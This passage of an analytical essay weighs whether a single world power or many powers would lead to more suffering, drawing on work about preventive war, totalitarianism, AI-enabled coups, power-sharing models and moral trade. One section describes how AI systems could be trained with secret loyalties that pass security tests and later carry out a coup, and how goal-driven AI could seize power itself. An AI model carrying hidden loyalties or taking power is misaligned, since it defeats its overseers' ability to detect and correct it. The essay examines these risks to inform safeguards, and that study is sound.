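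This argument assumes that bargaining fails because the leader can't credibly promise peace. If the second system makes a concession, it becomes weaker and the leader still gains from attacking. But the assumption is less convincing if the two systems could commit to peace by letting each other read their code or by building a joint successor.

The model also shows only who wins, without measuring how much people suffer. A sudden and complete victory might involve little fighting, while a failed attack leaves two hostile powers, each aware that the other may try to eliminate it. Reaching a single power by defeating rivals is therefore probably most dangerous when attack time is close to lag plus defence time, since both sides can then believe they will win.

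### Merging by agreement

Rivals can merge into a single power without any of them losing a war. Torges compares two agreements that AI developers could make to prevent conflict between their systems. They could build separate systems that bargain in compatible ways, or they could build one system together. He considers the joint system better for the world because it would remove the risk of bargaining between AI systems failing. An agreement to build it would also be harder to back out of and would end the race between the developers. But they would have to settle their disagreements inside the project, and pooling their talent might speed up AI development, so Torges holds this view only tentatively.

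Developers may still prefer separate systems because merging is harder. They would have to set up a shared administration and get two organisations to work together, while an agreement on compatible systems is largely self-enforcing. Suppose compatible systems leave a 2 percent risk of a conflict in which two developers would lose 100 each and the rest of the world would lose 1,000. A merger that removed this risk would reduce each developer's expected loss by 2, so neither would want it if merging meant losing 3 each. But it would also reduce the rest of the world's expected loss by 20. Developers who care about the rest of the world would therefore merge, and Torges thinks a few private companies that understood the stakes might do so, though he is more pessimistic about governments.

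History gives some support to this pessimism. Torges knows of no case in which rivals merged or built one joint system to solve a coordination problem. Countries have run joint projects such as the particle physics laboratory CERN, the Concorde airliner and the International Space Station, but mainly to share costs or expertise. Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb in the Quebec Agreement of 1943 because each had something to offer the other. They left out the Soviet Union, although it was their ally in the war.

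A partial merger of this kind can make conflict more likely. If three powers are equally strong and two of them merge, the third suddenly faces an opponent twice as strong as itself, and has the same reason to strike early as if one rival had doubled its strength alone. A merger by consent is therefore safe only if everyone who could start a war over it has agreed to it.

The Baruch Plan was the most ambitious attempt to include a rival. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all potentially dangerous nuclear activities, starting with uranium mines. It would inspect every country, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would destroy its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted nuclear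 weapons banned and existing bombs destroyed before controls began, and it insisted on keeping the veto. In December the commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Either order would have left one side vulnerable. Under the American proposal, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its nuclear programme while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet proposal, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building bombs in secret. A value handshake has the same problem, since whoever disarms first becomes vulnerable.

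The Baruch Plan would have let the United States and the Soviet Union keep their governments and armies, so it would not have created a singleton. The two countries still could not agree to share control over a single technology. One failed plan at the start of the Cold War doesn't prove that such agreements are impossible, and computer programs might disarm in smaller steps than governments can. But AI is harder to inspect than the mines and reactors the plan covered.

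In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a less demanding option, an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military systems to be distinguishable from civilian ones, for example through special hardware. They think traditional arms control will not work for AI, because civilian and military systems are often identical and inspectors would have to look into a country's economic and military secrets. Members of the cartel would remain independent, but states outside it might still see it as an alliance against them.

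### How concentrated frontier AI is now

No company or country appears to have a decisive strategic advantage from AI in October 2026. Many companies are developing advanced systems, and the United States and China are the leading countries. Mazarr writes that American officials and AI leaders assume they are ahead and can stay there. By most accounts, Chinese experts don't expect to be at a profound disadvantage soon, and they see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the most capable model.

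Open-weight models, such as China's DeepSeek and Qwen, make capability less concentrated because anyone can download and run them. Mazarr describes such models as less powerful, but Chinese experts think they could bring long-term influence over the AI the rest of the world uses. Even a clear lead in model quality wouldn't show what either side could do with its models in a war.

Outsiders also can't be sure how strong the leading developers' systems are. If companies keep their best models private, rivals may underestimate the companies' lead, or attack because they imagine a lead that doesn't exist.

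AI capability looks more concentrated if we count countries instead of companies. OpenAI and Anthropic compete, but both are American. A government that took control of all the AI companies on its territory could turn several competitors into one power, without necessarily having to defeat a foreign rival first.

Two proposals for AI policy would preserve at least two powers. Hendrycks and colleagues want to stop advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities from spreading, which would keep the number of powerful actors small. But they also want rivals to be able to prevent any one state from dominating, which is why they call their plan a "Multipolar Strategy". Mazarr wants the United States to avoid falling decisively behind while reassuring China that it will not use AI to subjugate others.

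The two governments took a small step towards reassurance in November 2024, when Joe Biden, then the American president, and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement did not limit how fast either country develops AI. If the two sides also had a reliable way to ask each other about an alarming development before acting on it, they might avoid an attack based on a false alarm. Asking would help much less if the alarm were true, because the country falling behind would still need a promise it could trust.

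## Suffering under a single power

Wars between powers end when only one power is left, but people can still suffer under it. In the earlier notation, most of that suffering counts towards *N*, but some counts towards *C*, because a single power can have a civil war.

### Rulers who want others to suffer

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, worry about people they call malevolent, who have very high levels of at least some of the four traits psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others without moral scruple), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They think Hitler, Stalin and Mao were such people. Stalin gave detailed instructions on how to torture his victims. Hitler had the executions of the men who tried to kill him in 1944 filmed, and according to his minister Albert Speer, he watched the film repeatedly.

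Malevolent people may be over-represented among rulers because they often crave power and will do more to get it. In an unstable country with little rule of law, anyone who hesitates to betray or murder is at a disadvantage. Suppose 1 percent of people are malevolent, and each is *k* times as likely as anyone else to become a dictator. The malevolent share of dictators is then

$$\frac{0.01\,k}{0.01\,k + 0.99}$$

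With *k* = 20 the share is about 17 percent, and with *k* = 100 it is about half.

Nobody has measured *k*, and Althaus and Baumann acknowledge several problems with the historical evidence. Historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm, power itself may corrupt people, and extremist ideologies have plausibly mattered much more than anyone's personality. On the last point, Althaus and Baumann reply that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did far less harm. This comparison is only suggestive, because both men inherited a state that had already crushed most of its opponents.

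A sadist who rules one of many countries can hurt only the people within his reach, and only until he dies or loses a war. Althaus and Baumann imagine a Hitler or Stalin who has obedient AGI and can upload his mind, which might make him immortal. If he controlled the whole world, nobody would be left to restrain him.

It might also be hard to keep such a person out of office. Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler for far too long, and Churchill, who saw that mistake, was confident he wasn't repeating it with Stalin. Most tests for dark traits are interviews or questionnaires, which a clever candidate can pass by lying. Althaus and Baumann therefore want researchers to develop measures that are hard to manipulate.

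A society can be cruel without a sadistic ruler. Sotala and Gloor point out that Romans watched gladiators kill each other for entertainment, and that many people today still think criminals should suffer severely. With better technology, a society could keep criminals alive forever to punish them, or fill its computer games with characters that feel pain. Players already kill thousands of opponents in a single game, so conscious characters could greatly outnumber the players.

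### Rule that nobody can overthrow

A totalitarian state tries to make its entire population completely subservient. The worst examples so far did not stay at their worst for long. Hitler's regime lasted only twelve years, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China became much less oppressive after Mao. In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) asks whether totalitarian rule is inherently short-lived or whether the world was lucky.

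Caplan argues that a totalitarian regime can last only if each new ruler is as committed as the last. A regime with freer rivals, he explains in extracts on Econlib (2005), has to let its future leaders learn from abroad, or it will fall dangerously far behind. What they learn may destroy their faith in the system. Without rivals, the regime could shut out foreign ideas and stagnate safely.

Suppose each new ruler has a probability *q* of dismantling the system. On average, 1/*q* rulers then hold power before a reformer arrives. If contact with freer countries makes *q* 25 percent, the system lasts for four rulers, or about a century if each rules for 25 years. If *q* falls to 5 percent without that contact, it lasts for twenty rulers, or five centuries.

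The Soviet Union and China fit this account fairly well, since both became less repressive after a ruler's death without losing a war. North Korea doesn't fit it, because the Kim family has ruled for more than 75 years, passing power down twice, beside a much richer and freer South Korea. Free neighbours don't guarantee reform, though these cases are too few to show how much such neighbours raise the odds.

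80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* says that military defeat, internal resistance and succession problems have brought down totalitarian regimes, and describes how AI could weaken each of these threats. A state with far better AI than its rivals might conquer or intimidate them. Automated surveillance could find dissidents before they organise. A dictator could leave an AI system in charge after his death, with error correction to keep its goals from drifting.

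Estimates of how likely stable totalitarianism is are mostly guesswork. On Econlib in 2008, Caplan gave a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours used what it calls a highly simplified calculation to put the chance of stable totalitarianism at less than 1 percent, because a regime would have to emerge, dominate much of the world and then entrench itself.

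### Indifference at full scale

A single power could also cause enormous suffering without wanting to hurt anyone. Sotala and Gloor note that humans evolved empathy for reasons that may not apply to an AI singleton, which never has to get along with equals. If creating minds that suffer helped it reach its goals, it might have no reason to refrain.

Sotala and Gloor worry that even an AI system that people had successfully taught to care about them might care only about humans, or about minds that closely resemble human ones. It could then look after every living person while running its economy on other minds that suffer. It might also simulate people to study their psychology and delete them afterwards, or simulate the evolution of life, including the hunger and predation, to estimate how common alien civilisations are.

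Peace might increase the suffering that research causes, because it frees resources from defence. Suppose two rival powers hold all the world's resources, and each spends 30 percent on defence and 1 percent of the rest on research that involves suffering minds. They then spend 0.7 percent of the total on that research. A single power that needed no defence and still spent 1 percent of its remaining resources on the research would spend the full 1 percent, which is over 40 percent more.

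A single power has no rival to keep up with, so it would only have to care a little about suffering to use painless minds, even if they were slightly less productive. It might also create fewer suffering minds by accident, depending on what suffering requires. Sotala and Gloor point out that simple programs are unlikely to suffer if suffering depends on a particular kind of self-model.

### An AI that narrowly misses its target

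An AI system with goals very close to ours could cause more suffering than one with alien goals. A system that only wanted to make as many paperclips as possible might kill everyone, but it would have little reason to fill the universe with human-like minds. A system with goals close to ours might want such minds to exist, and if its designers had left out some part of what makes life worth living, it might keep people alive for as long as possible without caring whether they could bear their lives. Writers on s-risks call this kind of failure a near miss.

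DiGiovanni argues that making AI systems do what people intend seems neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent s-risks. Partial progress could even backfire, partly because of near misses. Suppose an AI system that will control the world has a 50 percent chance of getting the right goals, a 5 percent chance of a near miss and a 45 percent chance of goals that have nothing to do with us. Better training changes these figures to 70, 10 and 20 percent. A good outcome becomes much more likely, but if only near misses cause astronomical suffering, the expected amount of it doubles.

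These numbers are invented, and better training might equally make near misses rarer. An AI system with alien goals could also cause suffering through its workers or simulations. But the example shows why some researchers want designs that fail harmlessly as well as designs that are less likely to fail. This matters more under a single power, because no other power could stop a flawed system or offer its victims refuge.

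### Succession, factions and civil war

People would still have reasons to fight if their state had no outside rivals. A ruler's death can start a contest between heirs who are each unsure how many generals support the other. People in a province may rebel because they can't trust a promise of autonomy. Most armed conflicts that researchers count today are already within states.

Civil wars in large empires have been as destructive as most wars between states. The Taiping Rebellion in China (1850–1864) killed perhaps 20 million people or more. Factions within a world government would have even more to fight over, because the winner would control the whole world.

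The earlier model of preventive war also applies inside a single power. Suppose a ruler plans to replace the army with autonomous weapons. The army's general has a 70 percent chance of winning a coup today but only a 10 percent chance once the weapons arrive. If a coup reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, acting now is worth 1.3 to the general. The ruler can offer everything there is to share today but can't credibly promise much for later, so the best peace the general can count on is worth 1.2. The general therefore strikes first. A ruler who foresees this has a reason to purge the army before announcing the weapons.

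A world government that could lose a civil war would not be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. This requirement makes singletons harder to build. A government may believe it has become a singleton and discover its mistake only when half its forces rebel.

If an AI system governs through copies of itself with the same goals, many of these conflicts may disappear, because the system doesn't die of old age and its copies have no dynasties to promote. But copies that learn from different experiences could still disagree, and people who share power with the system would keep their own ambitions.

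### Killings by governments

Governments have killed enormous numbers of people already under their control. 80,000 Hours estimates that totalitarian regimes killed over 100 million people in the twentieth century. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years.

Other estimates vary widely. The political scientist R. J. Rummel, who coined the word "democide" for murder by governments, estimated in *Death by Government* (1994) that governments murdered almost 170 million people from 1900 to 1987. He later raised his estimate to about 262 million, partly because he decided to count deaths from the famine during China's Great Leap Forward as murder. Estimates of how many people that famine killed range from about 15 million to 55 million.

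The disagreement over Stalin is even larger. Rummel attributed about 43 million killings to his rule. The historian Timothy Snyder, who had access to archives opened after the Soviet collapse, counts about 6 million deliberate killings, or 9 million including foreseeable deaths from hunger and deportation.

Scholars disagree about how many people died and which deaths count as killings. Only the number of deaths matters much for measuring suffering, since starvation is just as painful whether or not a government intended it. Even the low estimates add up to tens of millions of deaths.

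Some of the largest atrocities, such as the Holocaust and the war crimes of imperial Japan, took place during wars with other states, so they are weaker evidence about a world without such wars. But the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s, Stalin's purges and the Great Leap Forward happened while the Soviet Union and China were mostly at peace with their neighbours. A single power with no one to fight could still cause suffering on that scale. Astronomical suffering would require far more victims than any of these regimes could reach.

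### How a small group could seize power with AI

Today, anyone who wants to seize a government needs soldiers and officials to help, and any of them might expose the plot. Suppose a coup takes 1,000 people, and each has an independent 0.5 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that all of them keep quiet is less than 1 percent. If AI systems replace all but ten of them, that chance rises to 95 percent.

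*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes several ways AI could help someone seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. The leader of an AI company could train systems to be secretly loyal to that leader, so that military robots pass every security test and later carry out a coup. A few insiders could also keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan strategy, design weapons and break into computer systems. In the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*, Davidson also discusses how AI could speed up democratic backsliding, in which elected leaders gradually dismantle the limits on their own power.

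AI could also help the group stay in power. The economist Ludwig von Mises thought that dictators must follow public opinion or face revolution. Caplan (2007), in *Mises’ democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem*, argues that the threat of revolution restrains dictators much less than Mises believed. If Caplan is right, the people a dictator most needs to keep happy may be those who carry out orders, and AI could replace them.

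In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson suggests that this risk may be about as important as the risk from AI systems that pursue their own goals. The two risks may be linked. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who seize power this way have to trust their AI systems and can no longer easily use other people to control those systems. If the systems have their own goals, they could then seize power themselves.

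Nobody is known to have overthrown a government with AI, but a few companies already make decisions that affect who holds power. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* (2026) considers Glasswing, a programme through which Anthropic decides who may use some potentially dangerous AI capabilities. By all accounts the company has acted responsibly, but it uses its own criteria because no agreed framework exists. This gives a private company influence over which institutions can defend themselves, though it is far from a coup. In an interview with Qureshi in December 2025, Hadshar warned that gradual changes could also leave a small elite in control of political and economic decisions without anyone planning a coup.

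### Do rivals protect people or give rulers an excuse?

The legal scholar Ilya Somin, writing on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that people under a bad world government would have nowhere to go. Emigration has saved millions of people from oppressive governments. Free countries can also defeat a totalitarian state, as they helped to do with Nazi Germany, or set an example that makes its subjects want reform, as in the Soviet bloc.

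Other countries have not reliably protected people from oppressive governments. In 1938, delegates from 32 countries met at Évian in France to discuss Jewish refugees from Germany and Austria, and almost none of the countries agreed to admit many more. Vietnam overthrew the Khmer Rouge in 1979, but only after most of the killing. Intervention is least likely when the oppressive state is a power. No foreign army stopped China's Great Leap Forward, and trying would have been very dangerous.

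Rivals can also make repression worse. Herb Kahler, a reader who commented on Caplan's extracts, pointed out that would-be despots like a foreign enemy because it gives them an excuse to demand extraordinary powers. A world federation would deprive them of that excuse. Real threats can also worsen repression. In 1931 Stalin told industrial managers that the Soviet Union was fifty to a hundred years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up or be crushed. His drive to industrialise contributed to the famine that followed. Mao likewise launched the Great Leap Forward aiming to overtake Britain in steel production.

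A single power would lack this motive, but a despot could still invent internal enemies. Stalin accused many of his victims of spying for foreign countries. Without foreign countries, he could have accused them of plotting a rebellion.

Suppose rivals make a regime 50 percent crueler each year but shorten its life from five centuries to one, as in the succession example. Total suffering still falls by 70 percent. Rivals may therefore do more good by ending oppressive rule than by restraining it, if Caplan is right about their effect on succession. If he is wrong, and the regime would last equally long either way, the rivals in this example only add to the suffering.

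### Can a constitution restrain a single power?

A single power need not be a dictatorship. Its constitution could divide authority among a legislature, an executive and courts, guarantee individual rights and require regular elections. Citizens could then vote out a cruel ruler, even though they couldn't emigrate.

Somin doubts this would be enough. In the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, he argues that a world government would make voter ignorance worse. He also points out that totalitarian movements took over Germany, Italy and Russia during crises. No long-established, advanced democracy has fallen this way, but most people have never lived in one. A yearly takeover risk of only 0.1 percent would add up to about 10 percent over a century and 63 percent over a thousand years. Somin guesses that even if a world government forms, the chance of global totalitarianism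 within a century or two is far below 50 percent.

A constitution lasts only if those who might break it expect others to stop them. One way to create that expectation is to prevent anyone from controlling all the government's AI systems at once. Hadshar favours giving several branches of government access to the best AI, so that a legislature or court is not helpless against the executive. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also recommend checking systems for secret loyalties and buying those used in critical roles from several independent suppliers.

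Suppose a plotter must corrupt the AI systems of three branches to succeed, and has an independent 10 percent chance of corrupting each. The plot then has a one in a thousand chance of success. If all three branches use the same model, one hidden loyalty could corrupt them all, which would raise the chance to 10 percent.

Davidson also proposes AI systems that obey the law and report suspicious activity. They could refuse an illegal order even if every human in the chain of command had given in. This would work only if the people who train the systems don't write in an exception for themselves, and if whoever controls the government can't simply change the law.

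A deeper difficulty with dividing a single power is deciding how much force each branch should have. If the branches have none, the executive can ignore them. If each has enough to defeat the others or hold out against them, they may become rival powers, with the same problems of private information and commitment as before. The American Civil War began after states with their own militias refused to accept an election result. A constitution has to make the branches strong enough to resist a usurper together, without making any of them strong enough to fight the others alone. Many countries have managed this for long periods, but they relied on soldiers and officials who could refuse to obey.

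Even a working constitution would protect only those it recognises. The United States had elections, courts and a bill of rights for more than seventy years while millions of people lived in slavery. A world republic could likewise respect every citizen's rights while its companies used digital minds that suffer. Those minds would need legal protection and someone able to enforce it, because they could not vote or flee to another country.

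## One set of values in control or many

A cruel ruler can do less harm when others also hold power, but several rulers are more likely to include a cruel one. In the simplest case, the two effects cancel out exactly.

### Ten candidates

Suppose there are ten candidates to rule the world. One would cause suffering *S* if it controlled everything, and the other nine would cause none. If we pick one ruler at random, there is a 10 percent chance of *S*, so the expected suffering is 0.1 *S*. If we instead give each candidate a tenth of the world, the bad one causes a tenth as much suffering, so the result is 0.1 *S* for certain.

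The number of rulers changes the spread of outcomes but not the average. Someone who mostly fears the worst case may prefer ten shares, and someone who wants a good chance of a world without suffering may prefer the single ruler. Anyone who only wants to minimise expected suffering has no reason to prefer one over the other. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, applies the same equivalence to factions competing to control the future. If a faction values every additional bit of resources equally, it values a 20 percent chance of winning everything as much as a guaranteed 20 percent share.

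This result depends on four assumptions: the ten rulers never fight, they make no deals, chance alone decides who gets power, and the harm a ruler does is proportional to its share of power. Conflict between the ten rulers would add to the harm, while deals between them might reduce it. Dropping either of the other two assumptions could favour either one ruler or ten.

Malevolent people may be better at winning power. If the bad candidate is five times as likely to win as each of the others, it becomes the single ruler 36 percent of the time, and expected suffering rises to 0.36 *S*. But the same ruthlessness might also win that candidate 36 percent of a divided world, which again makes expected suffering equal in the two cases. Dividing power helps only if ruthlessness is less useful for gaining a large share than for gaining everything.

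To see what happens if harm isn't proportional, let *h*(*x*) be the suffering the bad candidate causes with a share *x* of the world. Ten shares lead to less expected suffering than one random ruler if

$$h(0.1) < 0.1\,h(1)$$

If harm grows with the square of the share, the bad candidate causes only 0.01 *S* with its tenth, and ten rulers are much better than one. This could happen if causing astronomical suffering takes a huge industrial base. If harm grows with the square root of the share, the bad candidate causes 0.32 *S*, and ten rulers are three times as bad as one. This could happen if what the candidate wants to do takes few resources.

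### If one AI in ten is aligned

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think many AI powers would probably be safer for humanity than one. They imagine that each new AGI has a 10 percent chance of having values aligned with ours. If a single superintelligence defeats all the others, it has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, but if a large population of superintelligences shares power, about 10 percent of them will be aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer the large population because it would include some advocates for humanity.

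By the reasoning about the ten candidates, though, a guaranteed 10 percent of the power is worth no more than a 10 percent chance of all of it. Their preference makes sense only if humanity's chance of survival isn't proportional to the share of power that aligned AIs hold. They give two reasons to think it isn't. A critical mass of aligned AIs might be enough to protect us, and people might gain influence by joining a coalition, as small states do. It also helps that keeping everyone on Earth alive would take only a tiny part of the resources of a civilisation that had settled space.

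The effect of having more AIs depends on the critical mass, meaning how many must be aligned for humanity to survive. If each AI independently has a 10 percent chance of being aligned and one aligned AI is enough, humanity's chance of survival is 65 percent with ten AIs and 99.5 percent with fifty. But if most of the AIs must be aligned, the chance falls from 10 percent with one AI to 0.03 percent with eleven.

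Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recognise that humanity could also end up as a "civilian casualty" of long wars between AIs, and that taking a one-time risk on a single AI might then be safer. If ten AIs gave humanity a 65 percent chance of surviving at first, but each year there was a 1 percent chance that a war between them wiped us out, humanity's chance of still being alive would fall below 10 percent in less than 190 years. With a single AI, that chance would stay at 10 percent from the start, provided an aligned AI kept us safe forever.

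The thought experiment is about survival, and the argument is weaker when applied to suffering. A few aligned AIs might protect every human, but unaligned ones would still control 90 percent of the resources and could use them to run minds that suffer. The expected amount of suffering would be the same as with a 90 percent chance of one unaligned AI controlling everything. To reduce it, the aligned AIs would have to influence what the unaligned ones do with their resources.

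### How a few people could shape most of the universe

*The value of moral diversity*, published by Forethought in April 2026, models one way to gain such influence. The model concerns the number of powerholders, who come in three types. Bodhisattvas want to fill as much of the universe as possible with diverse, flourishing beings. Rivals want just as much of the universe for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves or untouched space. Easygoers would be content with a pleasant Milky Way and care little about what lies beyond it.

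Suppose an auction distributes the resources of space among them. The easygoers bid up the price of nearby stars, but distant galaxies stay cheap, so bodhisattvas and rivals divide those between them. If there are *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals with equal resources, the future achieves this fraction of its possible value:

$$\frac{B}{R+B}$$

A bodhisattva can therefore end up with far more than its original share of power, because most people don't want what it wants. If one powerholder in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, a single ruler chosen at random has only a 0.01 percent chance of being a bodhisattva. Among a million powerholders, there will be about a hundred of each, and the bodhisattvas will get about half of the distant galaxies. Having many rulers is therefore better than having one if they can trade, though the two would be equal without trade.

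Once there is at least one bodhisattva or rival, adding more powerholders makes the outcome more predictable but doesn't improve it on average. Forethought is very unsure how rare bodhisattvas are. It estimates that 0.1 to 50 percent of people are committed enough to doing good, that 10 to 50 percent of those would reflect in the right way, and that 1 to 100 percent of those start from the right moral intuitions. Multiplying these gives a range from one person in four to one in a million. If rivals are about as rare, adding powerholders helps until there are roughly 100,000 to a million. If more than a tenth of powerholders are rivals, a few bodhisattvas make little difference.

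Forethought also considers goods that everyone values a little. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy, and each values copies of themselves a thousand times as much as a society of happy strangers. Left alone, they all make copies of themselves. But if they all agree to create happy strangers instead, each gets a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much, and is a thousand times better off by their own standards. In general, if people value the shared good *m* times as much as their private one, *N* people can gain from such a deal only if

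$$N > \frac{1}{m}$$

Forethought guesses that *m* is between one in a million and 1, so this mechanism also favours having up to about a million powerholders.

A third benefit is that powerholders who disagree can challenge one another as equals, while a lone dictator may hear only from flatterers and AI systems that agree with everything. Most of this benefit comes from having ten to a hundred powerholders instead of one. Some moral insights may also be so rare that only a few people would look for or defend them, and Forethought thinks having up to about 10,000 powerholders could help with that.

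### The destroyer

More powerholders also make it more likely that at least one wants to ruin everything. Forethought calls this type a destroyer and assumes in this version of the model that a single one reduces the value of the future to zero, for example by setting off a physical process that destroys the universe. If a fraction *d* of people are destroyers, the chance of at least one among *N* powerholders is

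$$1 - (1-d)^N$$

If one person in 10,000 is a destroyer, there is a 1 percent chance that a group of 100 powerholders includes at least one, and a 63 percent chance that a group of 10,000 does. The table combines these probabilities with the earlier figures, in which bodhisattvas and rivals each also make up one in 10,000 people.

| Powerholders | Average value without destroyers | Chance of at least one destroyer | Average value with destroyers |
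|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 10% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 63% | 16% |
| 100,000 | 50% | almost 100% | almost 0% |

With these rates, the best number of powerholders is about 5,500. If there are few powerholders, there is probably no bodhisattva among them, so a destroyer has little to ruin. If one in a million is a destroyer, the best number rises to about 27,000. Forethought guesses that the rate lies between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million, and finds that, given that range, adding powerholders helps until there are about 10,000.

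Considering only these effects, the paper concludes that the best number of powerholders is about ten thousand to a million. It gives the risk of a destroyer less weight than the benefits, arguing that anyone acting alone is unlikely to be able to do so much damage. The others would probably see the danger coming and could, for example, refuse to let a suspected destroyer leave the solar system without a commitment they could verify.

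Forethought warns that these numbers are very sensitive to guesses. The model assumes that the correct morality values every additional galaxy equally, and that powerholders differ as much as two randomly chosen people do. A small group that seized power together would probably be much more alike. If ten thousand powerholders belonged to a movement with only ten distinct sets of values, the model should treat them more like ten people. The model also leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power and the sort of person who tends to seize it. For these reasons, Forethought's best guess is that the ideal number of powerholders is higher than the model suggests.

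### If suffering comes first

The model measures how much of the universe flourishes, so its lowest score is zero, but for someone who gives suffering priority, a future can be much worse than an empty one. Forethought's *Better Futures* gives an example in which powerholders spend 1 percent of all resources on carrying out the worst possible threats. If good and bad things count equally, this lowers the value of the future by only 2 percentage points. If bad things count a hundred times as much as good things, the whole future is worse than nothing, even if the other 99 percent of resources produce as much good as possible.

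On such a view, the most dangerous powerholder is a tormentor, who would create vast numbers of suffering minds. The most valuable is a reducer, who would use its resources to persuade or pay others to cause less suffering. A bodhisattva might be neither, since a universe full of flourishing beings could still contain many miserable ones.

Suppose ordinary activity in a future society would cause 100 units of suffering as a by-product. One powerholder in 1,000 is a reducer, and a single reducer is enough to remove 80 of those units. One in 10,000 is a tormentor, and any tormentors add 50 units in total, however small their share of power. Expected suffering is almost 100 units with one powerholder, falls to a minimum of about 37 with roughly 3,000, and rises again to about 70 with 100,000.

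If tormentors would add 1,000 units instead of 50, the best number of powerholders is one. Each additional powerholder has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the reducer who removes 80 units, so it prevents at most 0.08 units on average. But it also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a tormentor, which adds about 0.1 units on average while the number of powerholders is small.

If a tormentor can instead do harm only in proportion to its share of power, adding powerholders no longer increases the expected harm from tormentors. It still improves the chance that at least one powerholder is a reducer, so more are better. Someone who gives suffering priority therefore can't simply adopt Forethought's range. They first need to know how much suffering a tormentor with a very small share of power could cause, and whether the other powerholders could prevent it.

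### Buying less suffering

A reducer may achieve a lot by trading. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, defines a moral trade as one "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares about animals, while Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and doesn't think animals matter morally. Paul agrees to stop eating meat in exchange for Victoria giving 1 percent of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the world is better as a result. Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, argues that well-designed deals of this kind can benefit even committed opponents, such as people on both sides of the abortion debate.

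Tomasik applies the idea to factions that might otherwise fight for control of the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild nature, including the suffering in it, and animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering even if most habitats disappear. If each side has a 50 percent chance of winning and values victory at 100, fighting is worth 50 to each. But the two sides could agree to eliminate only 60 percent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on, and to keep some members of every species. Tomasik supposes this would be worth about 60 to each side.

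A weaker faction can gain too. Suppose the welfarists have only a 20 percent chance of winning, and the best deals available satisfy

$$E = 100 - \frac{W^2}{100}$$

where *E* is the value to the ecologists and *W* the value to the welfarists. Fighting is worth 80 to the ecologists and 20 to the welfarists. A standard solution from bargaining theory, proposed by the mathematician John Nash, is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, (*W* − 20)(*E* − 80). Here it gives the welfarists about 34 and the ecologists about 88. The welfarists get much more than their share of power would suggest, which is also how the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation* describes the promise of compromise.

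Suffering that is only a by-product may be especially easy to prevent by paying. Tomasik suggests that people who want to reduce it could pay others to run programs that don't suffer, even if those are slightly more expensive. Suppose these reducers hold 5 percent of the world's resources, and everyone else uses workers that suffer because painless ones would take another 2 percent of their resources. The reducers could cover the whole difference with 1.9 percent of the world's resources and have 3.1 percent left. If painless workers would take another 10 percent, the reducers could cover only about half the difference, even if they spent everything they had.

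A single ruler chosen at random, by contrast, would have a 95 percent chance of not caring about the workers. That ruler would control everything, so the reducers would have nothing to offer. This is a strong argument for having many powerholders, though it depends on painless minds requiring fairly few resources.

Forethought similarly expects that a minority that cares about digital minds could considerably improve those minds' lives, as long as the others have to give up little. Suffering reducers also have an advantage in trading because most of them don't want to fill galaxies with anything, so they can give up resources that others want. Tomasik has serious doubts about settling space but would let others do it in exchange for stronger safeguards against suffering.

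This kind of compromise won't satisfy everyone. If two factions want the same galaxies for completely incompatible purposes and value each galaxy equally, a compromise is no better for them than a lottery for everything. A faction that would get more than twice as much value from twice the resources would even prefer the lottery. Tomasik adds that offering people money to compromise on something sacred may make them less willing, although they may accept a concession on something else they hold sacred. A powerholder who believes that sinners must suffer may refuse any offer to spare them.

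The parties also have to trust each other. Ord distinguishes trust that the other side will keep its promise from trust that it wouldn't have done the same thing without the deal. Victoria can check whether Paul still eats meat, but neither of them can be sure he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway. Reducers would have the same problem if a company asked them to pay for painless workers it had already planned to use.

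### When trade becomes extortion

If a group is willing to pay for less suffering, others have a reason to exaggerate how much suffering they would otherwise cause. Suppose the group pays 2 units to anyone who closes a factory whose workers suffer. If such a factory costs 1 unit to build, someone with no other use for it can build one just to collect the payment. The group can avoid this by paying only for changes to businesses that would have been profitable anyway, but that requires knowing what each owner would have done without the offer.

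An honest seller of painless labour leaves the reducers better off than if the seller didn't exist, while an extortionist leaves them worse off whether or not they give in.

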